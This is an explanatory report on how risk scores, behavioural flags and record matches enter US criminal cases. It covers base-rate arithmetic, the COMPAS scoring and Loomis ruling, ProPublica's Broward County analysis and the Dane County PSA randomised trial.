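# Automated risk scores and behavioural analysis in criminal cases: what happens when no one checks the output

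## How a computer's output enters a criminal case

Police forces, prosecutors, courts and prisons use software to help decide what to do about people. Some programs estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Others pick out people whose movements or spending look suspicious, or compare a face or number plate with police records. The legal power to act on the results stays with officials, such as the officer who makes a stop or the judge who orders detention. Systems differ greatly in how much these officials check the output before acting and in who is responsible if it was wrong.

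According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), a report to the president, AI in criminal justice consisted mostly of conventional statistics such as regression, though the use of image and language software was growing.

### Scores, flags and matches

A risk score is a number or category estimating how likely a person is to do something, such as reoffend or miss court. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a survey by the research institute RAND, describes tools of this kind as the most mature and widely deployed in the field. Courts, prisons and probation offices use them.

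A flag is a system's signal that a person, vehicle or pattern of behaviour deserves police attention. Many flags come from behavioural analysis, which means inferring suspicion, intent or truthfulness from patterns in movement, spending, speech or writing. Cameras can flag loitering, and ankle monitors can flag when the wearer crosses a boundary. Officers may act on a flag within minutes, which leaves little time to question it. Warren and colleagues describe how, in October 2025, a gun-detection system in Baltimore County flagged a student holding a bag of Doritos, and armed police turned up. The same system missed a real handgun during a school shooting in Nashville.

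A match is a claim that two records belong to the same person or thing. The number-plate reader is the simplest case. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which briefs the US Congress, explains that a camera photographs passing cars, an algorithm reads the plates, and the system can compare them with a "hot list" of wanted vehicles. Even a perfect reading can mislead an officer if the list is out of date. Facial recognition and DNA comparison also match records, but with messier data.

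The kind of output affects what anyone can check. A match is either right or wrong, and an officer can often find out which by looking again at the plate or the face. But a single outcome can't show whether a risk score was right. If a defendant with a 30% risk of missing court turns up, that doesn't make the score wrong, because seven in ten such defendants should turn up. A judge can still check whether the inputs were true and whether other facts about the defendant suggest a different risk.

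### What the law asks at each stage

In the United States, where most research on these tools comes from, officials must meet stricter legal requirements as a case moves towards a verdict.

The law requires the least of police when they are choosing whom to watch. The Fourth Amendment limits searches and seizures, but looking at a public street is usually neither. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that federal courts have generally rejected challenges to license plate readers, typically because a plate in plain view isn't private. Some judges have warned that a large enough camera network with AI added could go beyond what the amendment allows, but they haven't determined at what point.

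Phone records get more protection. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police looking for a robber had made Google produce location data for every phone within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of the robbery, and ended up with three names. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a search, even though the data covered only a short period. A search for evidence generally needs a warrant from a neutral magistrate. The Court left the lower court to decide whether the warrant in this case was good enough.

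To stop someone briefly, an officer needs reasonable suspicion, which the Supreme Court bases on "specific and articulable facts" suggesting that the person is involved in crime (Justia, *Detention Short of Arrest*). The closest precedent for behavioural flags is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *United States v. Sokolow*. Drug agents had stopped a man who travelled for 20 hours to spend 48 hours in Miami in July. The Court accepted that each fact about the trip fitted innocent travel, but held that together they amounted to reasonable suspicion. The man also fitted a "drug courier profile", a list of traits that the agency used to spot smugglers, but the Court said the facts had the same weight whether or not they appeared in a profile. McCormack (1991), a legal instructor at the FBI Academy, concluded that police must base each decision to detain on the individual facts available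 at the time. On that reading, a computer's flag is not itself one of those facts, so an officer who relies on it needs to know the facts behind it.

An arrest needs probable cause, which is more than suspicion and less than proof. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court described it as a practical judgement of probabilities based on all the facts and refused to reduce it to a formula. Probable cause is also the minimum for a criminal charge, but a prosecutor who has it may still decide not to charge. Warren and colleagues recommend to governments that algorithms alone should never determine charges, guilt or sentences, but they are not describing existing law.

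After a defendant is charged, the court decides whether to hold them in jail until trial. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, federal law presumes release unless the government shows at a hearing that the defendant is a risk to the community or is unlikely to return to court. Both are predictions, so risk scores fit most naturally at this stage.

Risk scores don't fit at trial, because a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt of what the defendant did, and a score concerns what the defendant may do later. A computer match can be evidence at trial because it helps show who was there. Scores are used at sentencing, where the judge has discretion within legal limits and typically considers the likelihood of reoffending as one factor. One tool used there is COMPAS, a commercial product whose maker publishes little about how it works.

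### Building a score

A risk score can be simple enough to work out on paper. In an invented score for the risk of missing court, a defendant gets two points for each court date missed in the past two years, up to four points, plus one point for a pending charge and one for being under 23. Those facts are the inputs and the points are the weights. Anyone with four or more points counts as "high risk", so four is the threshold.

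Real tools are often not much more complicated. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, is a weighted sum of nine factors, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges. The tool's developers appear to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard way of fitting probabilities to past cases, and then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

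In the invented score, a 22-year-old with one missed court date and a pending charge gets four points and is high risk. On their 23rd birthday they drop to three points and are no longer high risk, though little else about them has changed. The U.S. Department of Justice warns that a judge who sees only the category can't tell when someone is just over or just under the cutoff.

Past cases can help set the weights in a risk score, but they can't determine the threshold for detention. Suppose that 20% of defendants with exactly four points would miss court. If a court detains everyone with four or more points, then among those with exactly four, it jails four people who would have come to court for every one who wouldn't. If the threshold were set where the risk is 50%, that ratio would be one to one, but more of the people released would miss court. A court can use statistics to find the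 ratio, but whether preventing one absence justifies four needless detentions depends on how much liberty is worth. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. In practice, this choice is usually made during the tool's development or validation, so a technical team can end up making it.

### Measuring how good a score is

Accuracy, the share of predictions that come true, is a bad measure when the outcome is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Such a model is useless because it identifies none of the people who will reoffend.

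Researchers tend to report AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a tool ranks a random person who had the predicted outcome above a random person who didn't. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools. For sentencing tools, studies of more than 500 people gave 0.57 to 0.75. With an AUC of 0.70, a tool comparing a random person who reoffended with a random person who didn't would rank them in the wrong order about three times in ten. That is clearly better than guessing, but far from knowing what a particular person will do.

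AUC measures how well a tool ranks people by risk, not whether its probabilities are accurate, so halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged. The accuracy of the probabilities is called calibration. In a well-calibrated tool, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk go on to do what the tool predicts. Very few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, although a judge who reads "high risk" would surely want to know how high the risk is. It is sometimes lower than the label suggests. In a California comparison of pretrial tools cited by the U.S. Department of Justice, only about a sixth to a quarter of the people with the highest possible score were later arrested for a violent offence.

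The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly marks as having it. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and usually raises the false negative rate.

Error rates also depend on the base rate, meaning how common the outcome is in the group. Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 people reoffend in the first group and 200 in the second. In both groups, the tool labels 60% of those who reoffend as high risk, and 60% of the people it labels high risk do reoffend. In the first group, it wrongly labels 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second, it wrongly labels 80 of 800, or 10%. This difference can arise even if no one intended it. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that researchers have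 shown that, under realistic assumptions, it can be mathematically impossible to equalise several such measures at once.

### One million drivers

Base rates do the most damage when the thing the police are looking for is very rare. Suppose that one million drivers use a road network and 100 of them are drug traffickers. A system studies their routes. It catches 90% of the traffickers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. (All of these numbers are invented.)

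| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffickers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other drivers | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All drivers | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The system flags about 10,000 people, and only 90 of them, fewer than 1 in 100, are traffickers. A vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate, but a system that never flagged anyone would be 99.99% accurate.

A flagged driver has about a 1 in 112 chance of being a trafficker, compared with 1 in 10,000 for drivers in general. The flag is therefore a big help in deciding where to look next, but if police use it as their only reason to pull people over, they will stop more than a hundred innocent people for each trafficker. For half of the flagged drivers to be traffickers, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

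Checking flagged drivers against a second source of evidence can remove most of the false flags. If an officer checked each flagged driver against an unrelated source with the same error rates as the system, the check would pick out 81 of the 90 traffickers and about 100 of the 9,999 others, so nearly half of the people left would be traffickers. This holds only if the two sources' errors are independent. A second program running on the same camera data would probably repeat many of the first one's errors.

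### Validation and verification

Validation means testing a tool over many cases to learn how often it is right. It produces figures like the 90% and the 1% in the drivers example, but those figures don't show which of the 10,089 flagged drivers are the 90. An officer needs verification for that, which means someone able to reject an output checks it against evidence the system did not supply. With a plate reader, this could be as simple as reading the plate on the car and asking whether the listing is still current.

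The U.S. Department of Justice found that agencies frequently use risk tools without a recent test on the local population. A tool that works for one place and purpose may do much worse for another. Minnesota's corrections department compared a national tool with one designed for the state and found that the state tool did better. It concluded that risk tools tend to work better on the population they were designed for.

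*Gates* gives some support to the idea that a good enough track record can stand in for checking the individual case. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that if an informant is known for unusually reliable predictions, a tip can count even when the informant doesn't fully explain how they know. A police lawyer could say the same of well-tested software. That is a fair argument, but it depends on how the record is measured. An informant's record is the share of tips that turned out to be true. The driver system is 99% accurate, but more than 99 in 100 of its flags are wrong, so by that measure its record is very poor.

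### When nobody checks

In *United States v. Ventresca* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sworn application for a search warrant must set out the underlying circumstances, "not mere conclusions", so that the magistrate can make an independent judgement. "The software identified him" is a conclusion. If a magistrate signs a warrant on that basis, the finding of probable cause has in effect come from the program, at whatever threshold its developer chose. Likewise, if a judge detains everyone labelled "high risk", the developer's cut-off becomes the court's detention rule.

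A tool's official status as advisory is therefore a poor guide to its influence on a case. Warren and colleagues sort systems by how much room they leave for human judgement, from full automation, through mandatory human review, to decision support only. They also observe that individual risk scores, though "nominally advisory", often shape outcomes. The category describes the official's formal powers, but not whether the official had any other evidence to consider or any practical chance of rejecting the output.

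An unchecked bad flag can also affect a later risk score. The flag leads to an arrest, the arrest goes into the person's record, and the record feeds a score that a judge reads months later with no sign that the flag contributed to it. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that some scholars worry about this kind of circular process.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output when other available information should have led to a different decision. For example, an officer shows automation bias by stopping a car because a screen reports it as stolen, even though the plate in front of them plainly ends in a different digit. If the officer has no way of seeing the plate, the stop may be just as wrong, but it isn't automation bias. Human oversight means giving a person the duty and the power to monitor, correct or overrule a system, and the European Union's rules on it are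 partly an attempt to counter automation bias.

It is unclear how strong the tendency is in real cases. Judges often override risk scores, meaning they decide against the tool's recommendation, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But a judge can reject a sound score for a bad reason, and there is still little evidence on when overrides improve decisions and when they make them worse.

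## A secret score at sentencing: COMPAS and the Loomis case

To sensibly override a risk score, a judge needs some idea of what produced it, and that is hard to get with COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Northpointe, a company that became part of equivant in 2017, designed COMPAS to help corrections staff place people, supervise them and plan their treatment. Courts later began to consider its scores at sentencing. In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court had to decide whether that was fair to a defendant who couldn't find out how the company had calculated his score.

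### What goes in and what comes out

Staff fill in the 137-item COMPAS questionnaire using the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Some items are counts, such as previous arrests, and others are opinions, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The program turns the answers into an assessment of needs, such as housing or drug treatment, and a bar chart with scores from 1 to 10 for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) classes 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

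These numbers are ranks, so an 8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of reoffending. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) explains that a formula first produces a raw score, which can take any value. The program then converts it to the ten-point scale by comparing it with the scores of a reference population. The same answers could therefore get a different number if the company chose a different population.

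Northpointe's guide for practitioners prints the formula for violent reoffending. In tidier notation, it is:

violent risk = − (w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

Each w is a weight. The last three terms are subscales, each of which the program calculates from several answers. The company publishes which questions feed which subscale, but not how the answers combine or what the weights are. The formula shows that a violent past raises the score and that age lowers it, but no one outside the company can use it to calculate a score. *Machine Bias*, the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, reports that Northpointe said factors such as education and employment went into the prediction, but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

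Even the number of inputs is disputed. Critics often say there are 137. Equivant calls this false in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, saying that the risk assessment has six inputs and that most of the questions concern needs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, count up to 26 questions behind the violence score. Six and 26 could both be right if a subscale built from a dozen answers counts as one input.

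Rudin and colleagues also tried to recover part of the formula from scores given in Broward County, Florida, using people who seemed to have the lowest possible value on everything except age. Under the printed formula, these people's raw scores would fall in a straight line as age rose, but the decline slowed at older ages. For general reoffending, each extra year took about 0.056 off the raw score up to age 33, but only 0.021 after 50. This is a conjecture, since it rests on about 100 people and on guesses about answers the researchers couldn't see. Northpointe replied that the printed formula was an informal description and that the guide was not the place to discuss how the program transforms variables, which comes close to conceding the point. Rudin and colleagues answered, "It is an equation!" An official who read the company's guide would probably have misunderstood how age counted.

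### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court set out the facts in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. They charged him, as a repeat offender, with recklessly endangering safety, fleeing an officer, driving a vehicle without its owner's consent and two firearms offences. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing and to driving the vehicle without consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges, but under the plea agreement these were "read in", which allowed the judge to consider them when sentencing him for the two crimes he had admitted.

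The judge ordered a presentence report, a background report on the defendant. It came with a COMPAS chart that put Loomis at high risk on all three bars. The report also contained a warning from the state's corrections department that risk scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors "in determining the appropriate sentence".

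The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge then ruled out probation, saying that the crime was serious and that Loomis's record, including his record under supervision, and the risk assessment tools suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision. The maximum was seventeen and a half years in prison.

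Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a court using COMPAS doesn't know how the program compares a defendant with other people, or even whether those people are from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge turned Loomis down, saying that the score had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it.

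### Three arguments about due process

On appeal, Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways. First, he said it violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a plurality of the US Supreme Court had found that a judge denied a defendant due process by imposing a death sentence based partly on information that the defence never saw. Loomis said that a secret formula put him in much the same position.

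The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, because Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests and five or more returns to custody while on parole. He could have corrected any mistakes in the answers, or used other facts to argue that the scores were wrong.

This answers only part of the complaint. Being able to check the inputs was useful to Loomis, since a defendant would notice an error like a wrong arrest count. But he could not check whether the program had processed the inputs correctly. If he had shown that the count of 12 arrests should have been nine, neither he nor the judge could have said whether his score should drop by three points or stay the same.

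Loomis also argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, while COMPAS describes groups. The court agreed that COMPAS describes groups. It quoted corrections department guidance that someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision, will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. But it held that a judge could still use the score as one piece of information among others. The department expected its staff to disagree with about 10% of scores.

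His remaining argument was that COMPAS took account of gender. Because the formula was secret, the two sides couldn't agree on how. Loomis believed the program treated being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it compared men with men and women with women. The court ruled that using gender made the scores more accurate, without establishing which side was right about the method.

### The ruling and its limits

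In July 2016 the court upheld the sentence, with no justice dissenting, but restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may consider it in deciding whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision, but it must not be the deciding factor. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

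A judge would probably struggle to keep these rules apart, because deciding whether a defendant can be supervised safely in the community is a large part of deciding between probation and prison. Loomis's judge mentioned the risk tools when ruling out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given the score "little or no weight". It relied mainly on the judge's own explanation at a later hearing, when Loomis was already challenging the sentence.

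The score is also weak corroboration. By the court's own account, COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, and the judge had already weighed Loomis's history and found it bad. A high score based on the same history adds little new evidence, just as running a second program on the same camera footage adds little to what police know about a flagged driver.

Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack clarified that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson was more troubled, noting that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool, but the court refused it without giving a reason. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they consider it.

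Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, and it declined in June 2017. The ruling stayed in force in Wisconsin, but such a refusal doesn't endorse the lower court's decision, and courts in other states remained free to reach their own view.

### What a warning can do

The ruling requires every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to carry a written notice of the limits on its use. The notice should also tell the judge that:

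- the company has treated the weighing of factors and the calculation of scores as proprietary;
- scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately put minority offenders in higher risk categories;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, no one has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change;
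- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions, not for sentencing.

This information is useful, but it doesn't help anyone verify a score. A judge who has read the notice and is looking at a Black defendant with an 8 still can't tell whether to treat it as an 8, a 7 or a 5. The notice has the same wording whether the score is sound or the result of a typing error. A judge might respond by giving less weight to every COMPAS score, which would limit the damage from bad scores but reduce the influence of good ones just as much.

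The court itself said that it was not in a position to evaluate the reliability of the research it cited on COMPAS. A New York study had found satisfactory accuracy, a 2007 California report had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, and a 2010 California study had found the general scale good enough but not the violence scale. Trial judges, who have less time and fewer clerks, are expected to use a short summary of the same dispute to decide how much weight to give a score.

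The legal scholar Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote, finds it ironic that the ruling depends on the judge's freedom to discount the score when the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a defendant who has joined a drug treatment programme that isn't in the database. A judge who doesn't know how many points the defendant got for age or past crimes would find it hard to decide how far the programme should offset those points.

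Northpointe says that every agency using its tools already has full access to the variables, logic and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues reply that "the agency" doesn't include the person being scored. If the company is right, Wisconsin's corrections department could have recalculated Loomis's score and told the court whether it was correct, though the ruling doesn't require anyone to do so. This would have checked at least the arithmetic without making the formula public.

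### ProPublica's analysis of Broward County

The caution about minority offenders draws partly on work that ProPublica published seven weeks before the ruling. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and looked for new arrests within two years. They checked a sample of 400 cases and found that just under 4% of the matches were wrong. The main comparison covered the 7,214 people for whom they had two years of information, and they counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

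| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those with no new arrest, share scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share scored low | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored medium or high, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Among people whom police did not arrest again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among those whom police arrested again, white defendants were much more likely to have received a low score. Some critics said that ProPublica set the threshold too low by including medium scores, but the ratio of Black to white false positive rates was higher when it counted only high scores. The rates were then 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

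Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) open their article based on this analysis with two people. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter, scored 8 and had no new charges two years later. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery, scored 3 and went on to steal thousands of dollars' worth of electronics. The table is much better evidence than these two outcomes, which can't show that a risk score is wrong, let alone biased.

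Northpointe's reply relied on the bottom row. In both groups, about 60% of people with a medium or high score were arrested again, so the label meant roughly the same thing for both. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, went further and concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show any racial bias in COMPAS.

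### How both sides can be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected by a formula:

FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the base rate of reoffending in the group. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled higher risk who go on to reoffend.

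The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the tool flags Np × (1 − FNR) of them. For each reoffender it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV) / PPV people who don't reoffend. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by N(1 − p), the number of people who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

With ProPublica's unrounded counts, the three factors for Black defendants are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720. Their product is 0.448, which appears as 45% in the table. For white defendants the factors are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, with a product of 0.235.

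Suppose COMPAS had a PPV of 61% and an FNR of 37% for both groups. Its false positive rates would still be about 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, because the base rates differ. Chouldechova concludes that when base rates differ, a tool whose label is equally reliable for both groups can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates unless it predicts perfectly, which no tool does. Northpointe could adjust COMPAS to equalise the error rates, but then a "high" score would indicate a different likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

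The argument was about which kind of equality matters, and that depends on what officials do with the score. A judge deciding how seriously to take a "high" label will care about PPV. A person who would not have reoffended, but stays in jail because of the label, has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Chouldechova notes that some agencies use scores to direct help to high-risk people, and a false positive there may even be a benefit. At sentencing, a false positive can add years to a person's time in prison.

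The arithmetic doesn't show that the base rates are fair or even correct. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important error in the data for ProPublica's two-year samples, so 51% and 39% are best treated as rough, but the trade-off exists for any two unequal rates. A more serious problem is that the rates measure arrests, not crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that arrest data magnify racial disparities. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still exaggerate the danger that Black defendants pose.

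Researchers still disagree about whether COMPAS treats otherwise similar people differently by race. ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of similar age, sex, criminal record and later offending. Rudin and colleagues reject this finding, saying the analysis assumed that risk changes with age in a straight line. ProPublica's published regression in fact used three age bands, which is also crude because it treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike. After subtracting their own estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues found that the scores didn't necessarily depend on race.

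Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used methods designed to separate causes from correlations and found that race causes higher scores, and that models like COMPAS make the bias in the data worse. But they call the Broward records the training data, and those records describe people COMPAS had already scored. According to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), Northpointe built its pretrial scale from data on 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan. The finding about worsening bias is therefore better evidence about models trained on Broward data than about COMPAS itself. Researchers could test much of this directly if they had the real formula.

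### Is the secret formula any better?

The usual defence of trade secrecy, that companies won't invest in a product rivals can copy, would carry more weight if COMPAS predicted better than public alternatives. For *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked people with little or no criminal justice expertise to predict reoffending from short descriptions of Broward defendants. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, somewhat better than these people individually and somewhat worse than they did in groups. A scale using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

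Critics said that the experiment's design favoured the human participants. They learned after each prediction whether they had been right, so they could adjust. A judge may wait years to learn whether a defendant reoffended, or never find out. Nearly half of the defendants in the experiment had reoffended, and a later replication found that algorithms had a larger advantage over people when reoffending was rarer. The study is therefore weak evidence that an untrained person could do as well as COMPAS in a real court.

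These objections don't apply to the two-question scale, which got no feedback. But equivant said the researchers had probably built and tested that scale on the same data, which makes a tool look more accurate than it is. It also argued that the match with COMPAS counted in COMPAS's favour, because it confirmed that the tool meets the usual standard for its field. However, Rudin and colleagues cite work with results like Dressel and Farid's, in which simple models using age and counts of past crimes predicted reoffending as well as complicated ones on several datasets.

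One of these models predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 19 or 20, is 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three at any age. Rudin and colleagues don't recommend that courts use it, and it would be harsh on a 19-year-old with a clean record. But unlike Loomis, who had three bars on a chart, a defendant scored by this rule could see at once which part applied to them, check it against their record and tell the judge why it was a poor guide in their case.

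## Do judges follow risk scores? The Public Safety Assessment trial and related studies

The Wisconsin judge who sentenced Eric Loomis said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Nobody can test that claim in a single case, because the judge has already seen the score. Researchers can test it over many cases by giving judges a score in randomly chosen hearings and withholding it in the rest. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial of this kind from 2017 to 2019 with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score courts use when deciding what happens to people between arrest and trial.

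### Nine factors and a local rulebook

A foundation now called Arnold Ventures funded the PSA, which researchers finished in 2013. Court staff can calculate the score from records without interviewing anyone, and its weights are published, unlike those of COMPAS. The nine factors are the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, past misdemeanour convictions, past felony convictions, past convictions for violent crimes, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any past sentence to jail or prison. The PSA does not use race or gender.

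The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for an elevated risk of a new violent crime. It does not produce a recommendation. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) explains that each place uses its own Decision Making Framework to turn the scores into a recommendation, taking account of local law, policy and resources. The same scores might lead to a recommendation of release in one county and bail in another. This at least lets local officials, rather than the tool's developers, choose the threshold.

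### Bail hearings in Dane County

In Dane County, a judicial officer called a commissioner holds the first hearing after an arrest. The commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which means release on a written promise to return, and cash bail, which the person must pay to get out. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies to lend the money. Nobody used the state's procedure for holding someone without bail because it was too burdensome, so a commissioner who wanted to keep a person in jail set a high cash bail.

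Greiner and colleagues watched some of these hearings. Each took three to seven minutes, and a commissioner saw 20 to 40 people in an afternoon. The commissioner had the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the incident, could look up court records, and heard from a prosecutor and a public defender. If the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the commissioner usually ordered one.

The Associated Press (2019) described a hearing for a man who had three pending misdemeanour cases, including one over a fight with his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The commissioner, Brian Asmus, said, "I think it's a close call," and followed the recommendation of a signature bond. According to PBS Wisconsin, the man came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record, but then missed his sentencing hearing. An assessment of the PSA based on this case would have changed between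 the summer and the autumn.

### How the trial worked

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, call the PSA trial the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions, though experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier. Court staff calculated the PSA for every eligible case, but gave the commissioner a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which was coming next, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group.

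The trial randomised cases rather than commissioners. The same commissioners decided cases with and without the PSA, so a difference between the groups can't be due to one having stricter commissioners. But a commissioner who sees the PSA in every other case might learn how it scores people and apply that in the remaining cases, which would make the PSA's effect look smaller. Imai and colleagues checked whether the printout in one case influenced decisions in later ones and found no sign that it did, though slow learning over many months would be harder to detect.

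The trial also tested the whole printout, not just the score. Prosecutors told Greiner and colleagues that their own search of a person's criminal history was sometimes less thorough than the one done for the PSA, so some of the printout's effect could have come from a more complete criminal history. The lawyers in the hearing saw the printout too, so it could have influenced the commissioner through what they asked for.

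Judge Nicholas McNamara, who used the printouts when reviewing bail later in a case, looked at the scores for missing court and new arrests and at the records behind them. He paid little attention to the violence flag because he didn't know how it was calculated, although the formula was public.

### Why 70% agreement isn't 70% influence

The published analyses cover 1,891 people arrested in the first year of the trial, counting only each person's first case. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the commissioners' decisions with the recommendations, including those the commissioners never saw.

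| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended signature bond, commissioner ordered it | 510 | 543 |
| PSA recommended signature bond, commissioner set cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| PSA recommended cash bail, commissioner set it | 149 | 173 |
| PSA recommended cash bail, commissioner ordered signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Share of decisions matching the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

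In Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, commissioners who had not received the PSA's recommendation still agreed with it 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that figure as the rate at which judges who had received the recommendation followed it. The commissioners without it often agreed because they were looking at much the same facts, such as missed court dates and past convictions, and because most people get signature bonds anyway. If they had assigned signature bonds and cash bail at random, in the same proportions, they would still have matched the PSA about 57% of the time.

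The rise from 69.9% to 75.5% is the better measure of influence. This difference of 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18, has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be chance. When the PSA recommended cash bail, commissioners set it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When they had the printout, they still released nearly half of these people on a signature bond.

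Both groups had 705 signature bonds. The printout seems to have changed who got cash bail without changing how many people did. In their interim report, Greiner and colleagues also found that the types and amounts of bail varied less when the commissioner had the printout. That could be an advantage, since a person's bail should not depend much on who hears the case, but consistent decisions can still be wrong.

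### The outcomes nobody can observe

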